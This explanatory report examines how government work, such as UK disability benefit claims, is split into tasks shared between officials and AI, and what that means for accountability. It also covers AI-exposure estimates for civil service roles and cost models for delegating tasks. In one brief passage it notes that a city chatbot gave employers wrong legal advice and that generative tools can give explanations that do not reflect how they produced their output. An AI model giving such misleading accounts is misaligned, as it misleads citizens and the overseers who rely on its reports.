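# Dividing government work between officials and AI, task by task: effects on accountability, roles and human oversight

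## Tasks, roles and accountability in government work

Much of the contact between citizens and the state consists of cases, in which an office receives an application, a tax return or a report of an offence and an official decides what to do about it. Each case involves several tasks, such as reading the file, looking up a rule or drafting a letter. Public bodies now give some of these tasks to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, while an official still signs the decision. Researchers in public administration, law and computer science study how offices divide the work, how well officials can check the AI's output, and who is accountable when the result is wrong.

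### A benefit claim in eight tasks

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a British benefit that helps people with a long-term health condition or disability meet extra living costs. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs it and contracts outside providers to carry out the health assessments. The steps below are based on DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026), a study of claimants who disagreed, or might have disagreed, with their decision, and DWP's *PIP assessment guide part 1*, the manual for assessors.

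| Task | Who does it | Preparatory? | Discretion or judgement? | Legal effect on the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Take in the application: basic details, then a health questionnaire | Claimant, with a PIP agent or online | Yes | Hardly any | No, though failing to return the questionnaire in time can end the claim |
| 2. Choose the type of health assessment | Healthcare professional | Yes | Yes | No |
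| 3. Ask for further medical evidence where necessary | Healthcare professional | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. Assess the claimant and write a report | Healthcare professional | Yes | Yes, a great deal | No |
| 5. Decide on the award | DWP case manager | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Write the decision letter | DWP | No | Only over wording | No; it tells the claimant the outcome and how to challenge it |
| 7. Reconsider the decision on request | A different DWP case manager | No | Yes | Yes |
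| 8. Hear an appeal | Independent tribunal | No | Yes, as a court does | Yes |

A task is one piece of work with its own output. A role is the set of tasks an organisation assigns to one post, along with that post's grade and authority. The case manager's role, for instance, includes deciding claims and reconsidering claims that a colleague decided. Delegation means giving a task to another person or to an AI system while keeping responsibility for the result. DWP already delegates on a large scale, since the contractor's staff do the assessment and the department still makes the decision.

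The first four tasks come before the decision and determine what the decision-maker sees. DWP tries to keep them separate from the decision. A PIP assessment matches the claimant to "descriptors", standard statements of how well a person can manage an activity such as preparing food, and each descriptor carries points. DWP's *PIP assessment guide part 2* instructs healthcare professionals to ignore the points and the question of entitlement when they choose a descriptor, and DWP's guidance for its decision makers treats the choice as advice. The separation is limited in practice, because whoever recommends the descriptors in effect recommends a score, and the department's own research describes the assessment report in those terms. On the daily living part of the benefit, a claimant who scores eight points rather than seven receives £76.70 more a week at 2026/27 rates.

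Discretion is an official's lawful freedom to choose among several outcomes in a case. The PIP case manager has no discretion over whether a claimant who reaches eight points gets the standard rate, but does decide how much weight to give the report against the claimant's own evidence, and how long the award lasts. According to the government's public page, *Personal Independence Payment (PIP)*, a first award runs for anything from nine months to ten years, depending on whether the claimant's needs are likely to change. Scholars of bureaucracy usually count both weighing evidence and setting the award's length as discretion. A stricter definition would treat weighing evidence as a judgement about facts, though two careful officials can weigh the same file differently.

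An AI tool could be used at almost any of these points, for example to summarise the medical letters for the case manager or draft the decision letter. An AI agent goes further by planning and carrying out several steps towards a goal, using other software. On a PIP claim, an agent might identify a gap in the evidence, write to the claimant, file the reply and update the summary before an official opens the case.

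### Why offices tie tasks to posts

Each official task in the table belongs to a post, whoever holds it. The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of this arrangement in *Bureaucracy*, part of a work published after his death in 1920. In his account, a modern office assigns its regular activities as fixed official duties, attaches limited powers of command to those duties, and employs only people qualified to perform them. He contrasted this with rulers who acted through companions and court servants, whose commissions had no precise limits and lasted only as long as the matter in hand. Fixed jurisdiction establishes in advance who may do what, so nobody has to work it out after something goes wrong.

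The other features Weber describes make that arrangement enforceable. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and citizens can appeal from the lower to the higher through a regulated process. Supervision does not give the higher office the right to do the lower one's work. Offices also run on general rules that officials learn and on written files, which they preserve even in draft. Without a file, a supervisor or an appeal body would have only the official's memory to rely on. PIP follows the same logic, although the first challenge goes to another case manager rather than a higher office, and the second goes to a tribunal outside the department.

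Sager and Rosser (2021) stress in *Weberian Bureaucracy* that Weber's model is an "ideal type", a yardstick for comparing real cases, and that readers go wrong when they take it as a description or a recommendation. They also draw on a newer translation in which officials work "without any personal right to the post occupied", meaning that the duties belong to the office rather than its holder. An AI system doing official work fits this model poorly because it holds no post and has no jurisdiction of its own, and its contribution is not recorded in the file unless somebody arranges for it.

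### What it means to be accountable

In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Mark Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. The virtue is what people usually mean when they praise someone as "accountable". The mechanism is an arrangement through which somebody can call an official or an agency to account, and it is the more useful concept here because one can check whether it exists.

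*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. In an appeal against a Personal Independence Payment (PIP) decision, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is the actor and the tribunal is the forum. DWP must explain and justify what it did by supplying its decision, reasons and evidence. The tribunal can then question whether this information is adequate and whether DWP's conduct was legitimate, before passing judgement. DWP may face consequences, which in this case means that the tribunal replaces the decision.

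Bovens includes consequences in the definition of accountability because the possibility of facing them, even if a forum imposes none, distinguishes being called to account from merely providing information. He interprets consequences broadly, from fines and disciplinary measures to a minister's resignation or a ruined reputation. An ombudsman who can only make recommendations still counts as an accountability forum, because parliament can then put pressure on the minister.

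The definition also excludes much of what is taken for accountability. An agency that publishes the documentation of its risk model is transparent, but publishing alone does not make it accountable, because no particular forum has to read the documentation and nobody has to defend it. Control is broader than accountability, since a minister can steer an agency through orders and budgets without asking it to justify anything.

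The same conduct can come before several forums, which Bovens classes as political, legal, administrative, professional and social. Each examines a different question. A tribunal decides whether one PIP decision was right, an auditor checks whether the scheme spends money properly, and a nursing regulator considers whether the nurse who did the assessment met professional standards. A forum can also be available but never hear the case. In the 37 interviews that DWP published in 2026, some claimants found that the decision letter left out too much of their conversation with the assessor. Others could not recall reading that they could challenge the decision, and did not challenge it. Interviews on this scale cannot show how common these problems are, but they show that the information stage can fail before any debate starts.

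Legal liability, blame and moral responsibility are separate, and can fall on different people for the same error. Legal liability often falls on the organisation. Most Western countries accept that a corporate body can be liable, so a court can hold an agency to account without working out which official made the mistake. Blame tends to fall on senior people. Under ministerial responsibility, the minister publicly takes all the blame, even for decisions they never saw. Moral responsibility depends on what a person actually did. Bovens illustrates this with the frauds at Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, where a director who ordered secret accounts, a finance head who condoned them and a statistician who merely processed data would deserve quite different judgements.

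If a PIP case manager relies on a summary that leaves out a diagnosis, DWP must explain the decision to the tribunal and bears any liability, though the case manager may have done little wrong. In the extreme case, this creates a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

### How computers had already moved discretion

Discretion had been shifting away from front-line officials for decades before AI chatbots came into use. Accounts of this shift usually start with Michael Lipsky's 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy*. Lipsky argued that officials who deal directly with citizens, such as welfare workers and police officers, effectively make public policy, because their routines and ways of coping with pressure determine what people receive.

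Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, described how computers affected such officials in two Dutch agencies. In the first, which handled student grants, officials once had enormous latitude and often knew the students. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education. Women could receive smaller grants on the grounds that they could sew their own clothes.

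In the mid-1960s the department brought in computers to store data and print decisions. Automating one step then forced the department to standardise the earlier steps. A printed template needs categories, categories need a standard assessment, and a standard assessment needs a fixed set of data. By the early 1980s the official was still formally responsible but could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed.

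In the stage that Bovens and Zouridis call a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle individual cases, but through a screen and within limits set by the software. A 1986 law then spelled out the assessment in detail, and clerks entered forms into a computer, which made the decisions. A person looked at a case only if there was an objection. When applicants began to enter their own data, the clerks were no longer needed either. The result was a system-level bureaucracy, in which no official handles routine cases and the people who design the systems hold the key posts.

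Traffic fines, the other case, changed faster. Before 1990 a driver could reason with the police officer, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. Under the new system a camera records the number plate, a central agency sends out a fixed fine, and the law no longer allows that reduction.

Grants no longer depended on a glance out of the window, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research on comparable agencies where the legal quality of decisions rose strongly once expert systems fully supported them. But discretion had moved to the designers, who decide what a vague term in a statute means and which definition the software applies. The designers of the student grant system interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court rejected. A misreading in the software affects everyone to whom the rule applies, while a front-line official's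 mistake affects only the cases that official handles.

Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report that computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Officials decided the rest, including cases the software had flagged as a fraud risk. The agencies had also begun to use one another's decisions, so the income figure from a tax decision became an input to means-tested benefits elsewhere.

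Zouridis and his co-authors acknowledge limits to their thesis. It concerns "decision factories", agencies that apply if/then rules to thousands of similar cases, and makes no claim about schools or social work. Even within such agencies, some discretion survives. They cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that Dutch officials kept room for interpretation after computerisation and that the systems merely concealed it. In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, Goldsmith and Yang (2025) interpret the later literature as supporting both views, depending on the task, and argue that AI redistributes discretion across the levels of an organisation. Their paper is mainly conceptual, so the Dutch cases are stronger evidence, at least for routine decisions under detailed rules. The cases are much weaker evidence for work that depends on reading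 free text or talking to people.

### What "AI" refers to

Most people today would not call the Dutch systems of the 1980s AI, though some scholars do. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five types by what each lets officials and citizens do. Four groups are enough for most purposes.

Rule-based automation applies rules that people have written in code, as in the benefit eligibility platforms of several US states. Anyone with access can trace a decision back to a rule, and failures typically come from wrongly coded rules. Rules can discriminate even when they are easy to understand. For example, a rule that refuses a benefit after more than six months of continuous unemployment may exclude women on maternity leave.

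Predictive scoring derives its rules from past cases and produces a number or a flag. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a statistical model scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, and auditors can inspect how much each factor contributes. Rystrøm and colleagues call this a glass-box system. They classify models that even experts cannot trace separately, as black-box systems, because an office will struggle to give a citizen the real reason for such a model's score. DWP is testing a predictive model on Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the model identifies claims for review and that the department says staff will make all decisions. The model would take over the preparatory task of choosing which files an official opens.

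Generative tools write text using general-purpose models. An outside company has usually trained the model on broad data, and the office directs it with plain-language instructions. New York City's MyCity chatbot, meant to guide business owners through regulations, wrongly told employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips. A generative tool can also produce a fluent explanation of its output that does not reflect how it generated that output.

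AI agents can take actions as well as produce text. Estonia is rebuilding its government chatbot, Bürokratt, so that it can query public databases on its own initiative, and it may eventually coordinate the agents of different agencies. People have to check such systems while they run, because some steps will already have been taken by the time anyone reads the finished output.

Research on government AI often blurs these differences. Rystrøm and colleagues screened the most-cited papers of each year from 2019 to 2025 in leading journals of public administration and digital government, and reviewed the 91 that remained. They found that 50 (55%) give too little detail to tell which type of system they study, 31% motivate their work with one type and examine another, and 41% draw conclusions broader than their evidence supports. These rates are probably too low, because second coders could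 remove a criticism but not add one. Among the papers that do specify a system, 19 examine black-box models and 11 examine general-purpose ones. None examines agents, but this finding means less because ranking papers by citations works against recent topics.

A finding about "AI in government" from these years may well come from a system that produces a single score. An official who receives a risk score of 17 faces different problems from one who receives two pages of confidently worded prose, so evidence about the first may not apply to the second.

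### A smaller unit of delegation

The Dutch agencies handed over whole cases. DWP's contractors take on only the health assessment, which still includes an appointment of about an hour and a written report. A generative tool can be given much smaller tasks, such as condensing one hospital letter, searching for the rule on late questionnaires, or writing a single paragraph of a decision letter.

This is possible because general-purpose models accept ordinary prose. Earlier automation needed standard inputs, so an agency had to formalise every earlier step, build a system and, in both Dutch cases, work under a new law. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that offices can now fit such models into their procedures without specialised AI engineers. Where office rules permit it, a case manager can delegate ten minutes of reading to a model in the morning and do the same kind of reading personally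 that afternoon. Nobody has to redefine the role or consult a lawyer first, and the job description stays the same. A tribunal that later asks how the department reached its decision will find the case manager's name in the file, and perhaps no sign that software did part of the reading.

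## Breaking roles into tasks and estimating what AI could do

A department with tens of thousands of posts needs a systematic way to find work suited to AI, starting with a list of what its staff do. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, built such a list for the UK Civil Service from its job adverts and estimated the AI exposure of every task on it. Exposure is the estimated share of a task's content that current AI systems could perform. It measures technical potential, so a task can score highly even if the law, the budget or an old IT system prevents anyone from using AI on it.

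### From job adverts to task scores

The data consist of 283,484 vacancies that departments published between February 2018 and May 2026. One advert can recruit for many posts, as when the prison service hires nationally, so the vacancies cover 748,690 posts. The 83 departments and agencies in the data employ 94% of the Civil Service.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, read each advert and listed the tasks in order. Its instructions were to include only what the postholder would do on a typical day, and to leave out skills, team goals and vague responsibilities. This produced 2,729,344 tasks, an average of 9.6 per advert. There is no single correct way to divide a job into tasks. For 200 adverts that a human reviewer also broke down, the model listed an average of 12 tasks per advert and the reviewer listed eight.

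Claude and seven models from other companies then scored each task from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Each model had to write a sentence explaining its reasoning before giving a score. A score of 0 means AI can do no substantive part of the task, for example because somebody has to be physically present. At 0.3 or 0.4, AI can produce a first draft but a person still does the core reasoning. At 0.7 or 0.8, AI produces the main output, and a person reviews it and deals with exceptions. The task's exposure is the average of the eight scores.

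The results depend on both the wording of the instructions and the choice of model. When Ledingham and colleagues tested an early version on 5,623 tasks, removing the numerical bands from the scoring guide lowered scores by 13% on average. They also cite Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), who gave three leading models identical instructions and got average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6. Averaging scores from eight models reduces the dependence on any one model, but not on the scoring guide.

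The mix of jobs advertised also differs from the mix of jobs in the Civil Service. The Department for Work and Pensions has 17.1% of the staff in the data but posted only 2.9% of the vacancies. To correct for this, Ledingham and colleagues weighted each advert by the number of posts it offered, then used a technique called raking to adjust the weights until the totals matched official staff numbers by department, grade and profession. Raking cannot correct for differences between rarely advertised jobs and the advertised jobs in the same department, grade and profession.

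### A role's mean exposure and dispersion

Adverts do not state how much time each task takes. Ledingham and colleagues assume that employers list the most time-consuming duties first, so they give each task three-quarters of the weight of the task above it. For a role with n tasks that score x₁, x₂, … xₙ in the order of the advert, the weight of task j is:

wⱼ = 0.75ʲ⁻¹ ÷ (1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … + 0.75ⁿ⁻¹)

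Dividing by the sum in brackets makes the weights add up to 1. The role's mean exposure (μ) is the weighted average of its scores:

μ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Its dispersion (σ²) is the weighted variance, which measures how far the tasks differ from that average:

σ² = w₁(x₁ − μ)² + w₂(x₂ − μ)² + … + wₙ(xₙ − μ)²

Dispersion is zero when every task has the same score. The table applies the formulas to an invented casework role.

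| Task, in advert order | Score | Weight | Hours in a 37-hour week | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise case files | 0.8 | 0.328 | 12.1 | 0.262 |
| Draft decision letters | 0.6 | 0.246 | 9.1 | 0.148 |
| Interview claimants | 0.2 | 0.184 | 6.8 | 0.037 |
| Visit claimants at home | 0.1 | 0.138 | 5.1 | 0.014 |
| Decide disputed claims | 0.3 | 0.104 | 3.8 | 0.031 |

The last column sums to a mean exposure of about 0.49. The dispersion is about 0.075, and most of it comes from the file summaries, which score far above the mean, and the home visits, which score far below it.

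The order in which the advert lists tasks can change the mean for a single role considerably. With equal weights the mean would be 0.40, and if the advert listed the same five tasks in reverse it would be 0.33. The factor of 0.75 comes from conversations with hiring managers, and nobody has checked it against records of working time. Ledingham and colleagues found that other values changed their overall results little, so the assumption is a bigger problem for a manager looking at one post than for estimates of the whole workforce.

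### Most of the variation is inside roles

Average exposure across the workforce is 36.3%. It varies little by seniority, with grade averages from 30% to 37%. It varies more across professions (31% to 48%) and departments (29% to 45%), which suggests that exposure depends more on the content of the work than on seniority.

Ledingham and colleagues then split the total variation in exposure into differences among the tasks within a role and differences between the averages of roles. Differences within roles account for 65.3%. Profession and grade together explain only 4.0% of the total, and adding the department raises this to 13.4%. Two officials with the same profession and grade can therefore have quite different exposure, and each probably has some tasks that AI could largely do and others that it could hardly do at all.

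Many earlier studies gave one score to a whole occupation, using a standard list of tasks. For economists, the American O*NET database lists 13 tasks, including teaching economics and testifying at legislative hearings. Scored the same way, those tasks have an average exposure of 0.53, compared with 0.61 for the 12 tasks in the international classification ISCO-08 and 0.39 for the 2,818 adverts for government economists. Judging by the adverts, a department that relied on either standard list would overestimate how much of its economists' work AI could do.

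Some of the 65.3% may be noise, because a mistaken score for one task adds to the variation within its role, while such mistakes partly cancel out in the role's average. Ledingham and colleagues ruled out another possible artefact, the number of tasks in an advert, which explains only about 2% of the differences between roles in how much their task scores vary.

### Four groups of roles

The mean and dispersion of a role's exposure together suggest how an employer might respond. Ledingham and colleagues first separate out the quarter of the workforce with the highest mean exposure. Within that group, they call the quarter with the least dispersion "displacement" roles and the rest "augmentation" roles. Among the other three-quarters of the workforce, they call the quarter with the most dispersion "concentrated" roles and the rest "insulated" roles.

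| Group | Average exposure | Average dispersion | Staff (full-time equivalent) | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 0.484 | 0.0065 | 30,730 | Workforce planning and retraining |
| Augmentation | 0.473 | 0.0193 | 92,197 | Redesign the role |
| Concentrated | 0.346 | 0.0272 | 92,053 | Automate a few specific tasks |
| Insulated | 0.319 | 0.0095 | 276,730 | Little beyond general-purpose assistants |

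In a displacement role, most tasks are about equally exposed to AI, which leaves little other work to build a job around. Augmentation roles have almost the same average exposure, but they include some tasks that AI can do much less of, and the postholder could spend more time on those. Neither label is a prediction about any particular post.

The number of staff in each group follows from the sorting rule. The displacement group is a quarter of a quarter of the workforce, or 6.25%, so it would contain about 31,000 of the 491,710 staff however capable AI was. If the rule used halves instead of quarters, each group would contain 25% of staff. There is also no natural gap between the groups. Roles with about 81,000 staff are only just inside the insulated group, and a small change in the cut-offs would move many of them out.

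The invented casework role belongs in the augmentation group because its mean of 0.49 is above the cut-off of 0.417. With equal weights, its mean falls to 0.40 and it becomes a concentrated role. The suggested response, redesigning the job or automating one or two tasks, therefore depends on an untested assumption about the order of adverts. High dispersion also does not show that an office can separate the tasks safely, because some tasks form strong bundles that lose value when split up.

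### How far to trust the scores

The eight models' average exposure scores ranged from 0.27, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, to 0.44, from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen3. Their rankings of tasks by exposure were more consistent. The rank correlation between pairs of models, which would be 1 if they put all tasks in the same order, averaged 0.76. The rankings are therefore more trustworthy than the figure of 36.3%.

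Some of the models' sharpest disagreements were over clerical tasks. Three models gave photocopying and scanning documents a score of 0 because somebody has to handle the paper, while another gave it 1.0 because existing technology can automate the work, so the average of 0.44 reflects neither view. Of the tasks with the most disagreement, 82% come from Administrative Officer roles, a junior grade that makes up about a quarter of staff. The average scores for these tasks may hide disagreement about what counts as doing them.

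Ledingham and colleagues also compared the models' scores with those of 15 specialists in developing and evaluating AI tools for the Civil Service. The specialists used the same scoring guide to score 71 tasks from ten roles. The models' average score correlated closely with the specialists' average (0.89) and was about 0.04 lower.

The reviewers agreed with one another much less than the models did. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.36, compared with 0.67 for the models. To estimate how well a second panel of experts would have done, Ledingham and colleagues repeatedly split the reviewers at random into groups of eight and seven. The average score of the eight had a correlation of 0.89 with that of the seven, and the models' average had a correlation of 0.87.

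The models can therefore stand in for a panel of such reviewers. The same finding is much weaker evidence that AI can do the tasks, because nobody gave the tasks to an AI system and marked the results. Language models and people who build AI tools could also share the same mistaken view of a job that neither has done.

Ledingham and colleagues also checked the exposure scores against data Anthropic publishes on how people use Claude. They measured how closely the wording of each Civil Service task resembles that of 680 tasks in those data. Tasks that resemble common uses tend to have higher exposure scores, but the correlation is weak, at 0.28 for tasks and 0.39 for whole vacancies.

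The scores also go out of date. When older versions of two of the models rescored the tasks in 10,000 vacancies, their scores were about 0.1 lower on average. If that pattern continues, models released since the study would put average exposure above 36.3%. The order of roles also changed. Role scores from the old and new versions correlated at only 0.54 for Llama and 0.36 for Amazon's Nova, compared with 0.68 between two current models from different companies. A department that ranks its posts by exposure this year may get a noticeably different ranking from the next generation of models.

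Finally, adverts may not match the work people do, because employers write them to attract applicants and sometimes reuse old ones, and a job can change after someone starts. Ledingham and colleagues say that, in their experience, Civil Service adverts tend to leave out routine administration, which is probably more exposed than the rest. This omission would make the 36.3% figure too low. It could also put a role in the wrong group, because the missing tasks would change its mean and dispersion.

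### Estimates based on working time

Time diaries avoid some of these problems. In early 2024 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) ran a pilot survey in which public-sector workers in Great Britain kept an online diary over two 24-hour periods (Nguyen, 2025, *Working time in the public sector*). The survey covered teachers, health workers and police officers as well as civil servants.

The diaries show a good deal of work that a recruiter might not mention. Staff spent about 60% of their working time on activities common across public services, such as meetings, data analysis and keeping records, rather than on the core service. Staff who do not usually deal with the public spent 17% of their time on records management, compared with 6% for frontline staff. The diaries also show that tasks overlap, which a list of separate tasks with fixed hours cannot capture. Workers were doing more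 than one thing at once for 16% of their time, and in about half of that time they were managing records. The ONS advises caution with all of these figures because the survey was a pilot.

*Mapping the potential* (Onslow, Poletaev and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Alan Turing Institute, used the diaries to estimate that generative AI could support activities that take up about 41% of public-sector time. The researchers gave each of 91 activities a score between 0 and 1, based on how complex it is, how much it depends on dealing with people and how serious mistakes would be, according to *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work* (Werner, 2025). The estimate is highest in education (49%) and lowest in healthcare (33%). It is 38% for frontline workers and 46% for other staff.

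The similar figures of 41% and 36.3% do not confirm each other, because the Turing estimate covers a much larger workforce and "support" is a looser standard than "perform". AI might support a meeting by drafting the agenda, for example, without doing any of the talking. The diaries are better evidence of how people spend their time. The adverts are more useful for studying individual roles, because there are hundreds of thousands of them and they describe each post's tasks separately.

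Estimates can vary far more when researchers measure something other than hours. In 2024, Turing researchers counted transactions between citizens and government. Computer Weekly's *Turing Institute* reported their conclusion that government could easily automate 84% of about 143 million complex but repetitive transactions. The researchers had chosen this group because these transactions take the most effort and offer the most potential, so the high percentage is unsurprising and does not mean that AI could do 84% of officials' work.

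### Exposure, adoption and savings

Adoption, meaning people's actual use of AI, does not simply follow exposure. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public-sector workers in ten countries. In the UK, 55% had used generative AI at work, up from 22% in a 2023 survey. These levels are probably too high for the workforce as a whole, because the researchers recruited people through an online survey platform and did not weight the answers.

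The survey counts users rather than hours, so someone who drafts one email a week counts the same as someone who uses AI all day. More than 70% of users wrote emails with AI, and over half used it for documents and reports. Work with members of the public was the least common use in every profession. Public First, a consultancy, found a similar pattern in the UK, where 26% of the public-sector workers it surveyed used AI to improve workflows and 17% used it for advanced or technical tasks.

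Frontline staff have lower estimated exposure than their colleagues, yet across all the countries in the survey they were at least as likely to have used generative AI (71% against 64%). This may be because almost everyone has some emails or paperwork. An exposure score may indicate how much of a job AI could do, but it is a poor guide to whether the person in that job has started using it.

Staff have often started using AI before their employers adopted it. In the EU countries, 65% of respondents had used generative AI, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. Among the UK respondents, only 36% said their organisation had done so. Esnaashari and colleagues also found that only 8% of UK respondents had heard of the government's framework for using generative AI, which had been out for over a year. In many offices, then, individual workers are deciding which tasks to give to AI,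 and their managers may have no record of it.

Ledingham and colleagues multiplied each role's salary by its mean exposure and added the results, getting £7.54 billion out of an annual salary bill of £21.08 billion. They describe this as the scale of technically exposed work and do not claim that the government could save it. More than half of the £7.54 billion, £4.12 billion, comes from insulated roles, where they expect little change.

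One of their examples shows why the total is not a saving. A human resources post has an average salary of £47,770 and an exposure of 0.444, so about £21,200 of the salary counts towards the total. If AI took over all of that work, the department would still employ one person on £47,770, and would also have to pay for the software and for someone's time checking the output. The gain would be whatever the postholder did with the freed hours, unless the department combined the remaining work with another post and cut one of the two.

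The calculation may underestimate savings for displacement roles, because a department saves the whole salary when it does not replace someone who leaves. Civil Service rules commit employers to trying to avoid compulsory redundancies, so any such savings would probably build up slowly as people resign or retire. Recruitment has weakened in the more exposed occupations since ChatGPT came out, though the data cannot show that AI is the reason.

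Other estimates convert exposure into amounts of public services. *AI and the Public Sector*, a 2024 report that Google Cloud commissioned, suggests that generative AI could free up enough resources for an extra 3.7 million GP appointments, or the equivalent of more than 160,000 police officers. These conversions assume that minutes saved across many people's days add up to whole appointments and officers. But ten minutes that a police officer saves on a report at the end of a shift may not add any time on patrol.

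Trials of AI tools have reported much smaller effects than the exposure figures might suggest. Civil servants who tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to government figures that Computer Weekly reported. That is about 6% of a standard Civil Service working day.

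## When handing a task to AI pays, and when splitting the role does harm

Before a department gives a task to AI, it needs to know how much time this would save, such as the 26 minutes a day from the Copilot trial. It also needs to know how much work it takes to check the output, how much harm would come from errors the official misses, and whether and how the change would affect the official's remaining work.

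### A test for one task

Delegating a task to AI pays when:

running cost + checking cost + (AI error rate × share of errors missed × loss per error) < cost of the official's time + (human error rate × loss per error)

The left side is the cost when AI does the task and an official checks it, and the right side is the cost when the official does it alone.

Suppose, as an illustration, that the task is to summarise a claimant's medical letters. The software costs £1 per summary, and the official spends £10 worth of time checking it. The AI makes a serious error in 5% of summaries, the official misses half of those errors, and each missed error causes a loss of £400. An official working alone spends £30 worth of time on each summary and makes a serious error in 2% of them.

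| Cost per summary | AI with a check | Official alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software | £1 | £0 |
| Official's time | £10 | £30 |
| Expected loss at £400 per error | £10 | £8 |
| Total at £400 per error | £21 | £38 |
| Total at £4,000 per error | £111 | £110 |

Delegation saves £17 per summary if an error costs £400, breaks even at £3,800, and loses £1 at £4,000. For comparison, a claimant wrongly denied PIP's standard daily living rate of £76.70 a week loses about £380 if DWP corrects the mistake after five weeks, and nearly £4,000 if it takes a year. Whether delegation saves money can therefore depend on how quickly somebody notices the error.

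Higher stakes count against delegation here because 2.5% of the AI summaries contain an uncaught error, compared with 2% of the official's. If the official caught 70% of the AI's errors instead of half, the AI figure would fall to 1.5% and higher stakes would favour delegation. Whether to delegate can therefore depend on the share of errors missed, which a department often has to guess.

The check also has to save more than the £10 it costs. If an error costs £400, the check prevents an average loss of £10, so the department would do equally well without it. If an error costs £4,000, the check prevents an average loss of £100.

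These results depend on counting the right losses. When DWP underpays a claimant, it keeps the money, so a test based only on the department's budget would treat some errors as savings. The loss should include the harm to the claimant as well as the cost of any reconsideration and appeal. Some harms are hard to value in money. *AI and the Public Sector*, a 2026 report by the Open Rights Group with the same title as Google Cloud's, sorts public-service tasks by how much they vary and how vulnerable people's rights are if something goes wrong. It places tasks at the less vulnerable end if errors would not interfere with human rights, or if the interference is reversible.

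The test leaves out the fixed cost of setting up a tool. According to MIT Sloan's *Scale makes firms' automation efforts worth the investment*, automation pays only if an organisation does the task often enough to spread that cost. If a tool costs £50,000 to introduce and saves £17 per summary, it needs to produce about 2,900 summaries to recover that cost. But scale also multiplies any systematic error, as it did with the travel-expense rule in the Dutch student grant software.

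### The cost to the official's other tasks

A case manager who reads the medical letters to summarise them may also remember details that help them question a claimant, weigh conflicting reports or explain the decision. If AI does the reading, the case manager may do those other tasks more slowly or less well.

Suppose this costs £20 per case. Delegating then costs £41 instead of £21, which is more than the £38 for the official working alone. This reverses the first result, even though the AI is no less accurate and the check is no worse.

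This £20 is harder to measure than the other terms because it arises in other tasks, perhaps weeks later. It could also be negative, if the official uses the time saved to do the rest of the job better. Much of the economics of job design examines what makes this cost large or small.

### Specialisation and coordination

People usually get better at a task when they concentrate on it, but the more people share a piece of work, the more effort they spend fitting the parts together. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy modelled this trade-off in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992). In simplified form, if n specialists share the work, output per person is B(n) − C(n), where B is the benefit of specialisation and C is the cost of coordination. Both grow with n. Dividing the work further makes sense only while another specialist adds more to B than to C.

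In the summary example, the benefit of specialisation is that £1 of software replaces £30 of reading. The £10 check and the £20 of lost knowledge are coordination costs, and together with the slightly higher loss from errors they use up all of the gain. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) treats the loss of context between workers as one of the reasons tasks stay together in one job. AI that only reduces this loss, for instance by giving a new case manager a good account of what a colleague did, can change which tasks belong in which job without automating any of them. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the recent theory. Cheaper coordination may therefore lead a department to split roles that it once had good reason to keep whole.

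Discretion makes work harder to divide. In Dessein and Santos's model in *The Demand for Coordination*, employees' discretion limits specialisation more than the importance of coordination does. Someone who adapts their work to the details of a case has to tell colleagues what they changed, and some of that information gets lost. The Dutch student grant agency avoided this problem by removing most of the discretion, so its clerks could enter a form without knowing anything else about the student. A PIP case manager still has to weigh conflicting evidence, so a summary that leaves out the conflict omits information they need to make the decision.

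### Weak and strong bundles

In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) apply this reasoning to AI by modelling a job with two tasks. AI can help a person with one task while the person still does both, or it can do that task alone, leaving the person with the other. The job is a weak bundle if separating the tasks costs little and a strong bundle if it costs a lot. In a weak bundle, AI takes over a task and the job narrows. In a strong bundle, AI improves the person's work, but the person still does both tasks.

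In the model, narrowing weak-bundle jobs leads to the usual replacement of workers only if demand for the product is sufficiently inelastic, growing little when the price falls. This is probably true of much casework. Finding a cheaper way to process disability claims does not lead more people to claim, so faster processing is more likely to reduce the need for staff than to create more work. An office with a long backlog is a temporary exception.

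Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, an essay by Luis Garicano, lists three traits that make a bundle stronger:

- Unpredictable demand. If staff cannot tell in advance which cases will turn out to be difficult, they cannot send the easy ones to AI and the hard ones to a person. A manager at a Chinese customer service company that had used AI for two years said that constant switching between the two would cost too much.
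- Spillovers between tasks. A radiologist who has talked to the patient and read the clinical record interprets the scan better than one who sees only the image.
- Joint output that is hard to measure. If AI drafts a document, a person signs it and the result is wrong, it may be impossible to separate their contributions.

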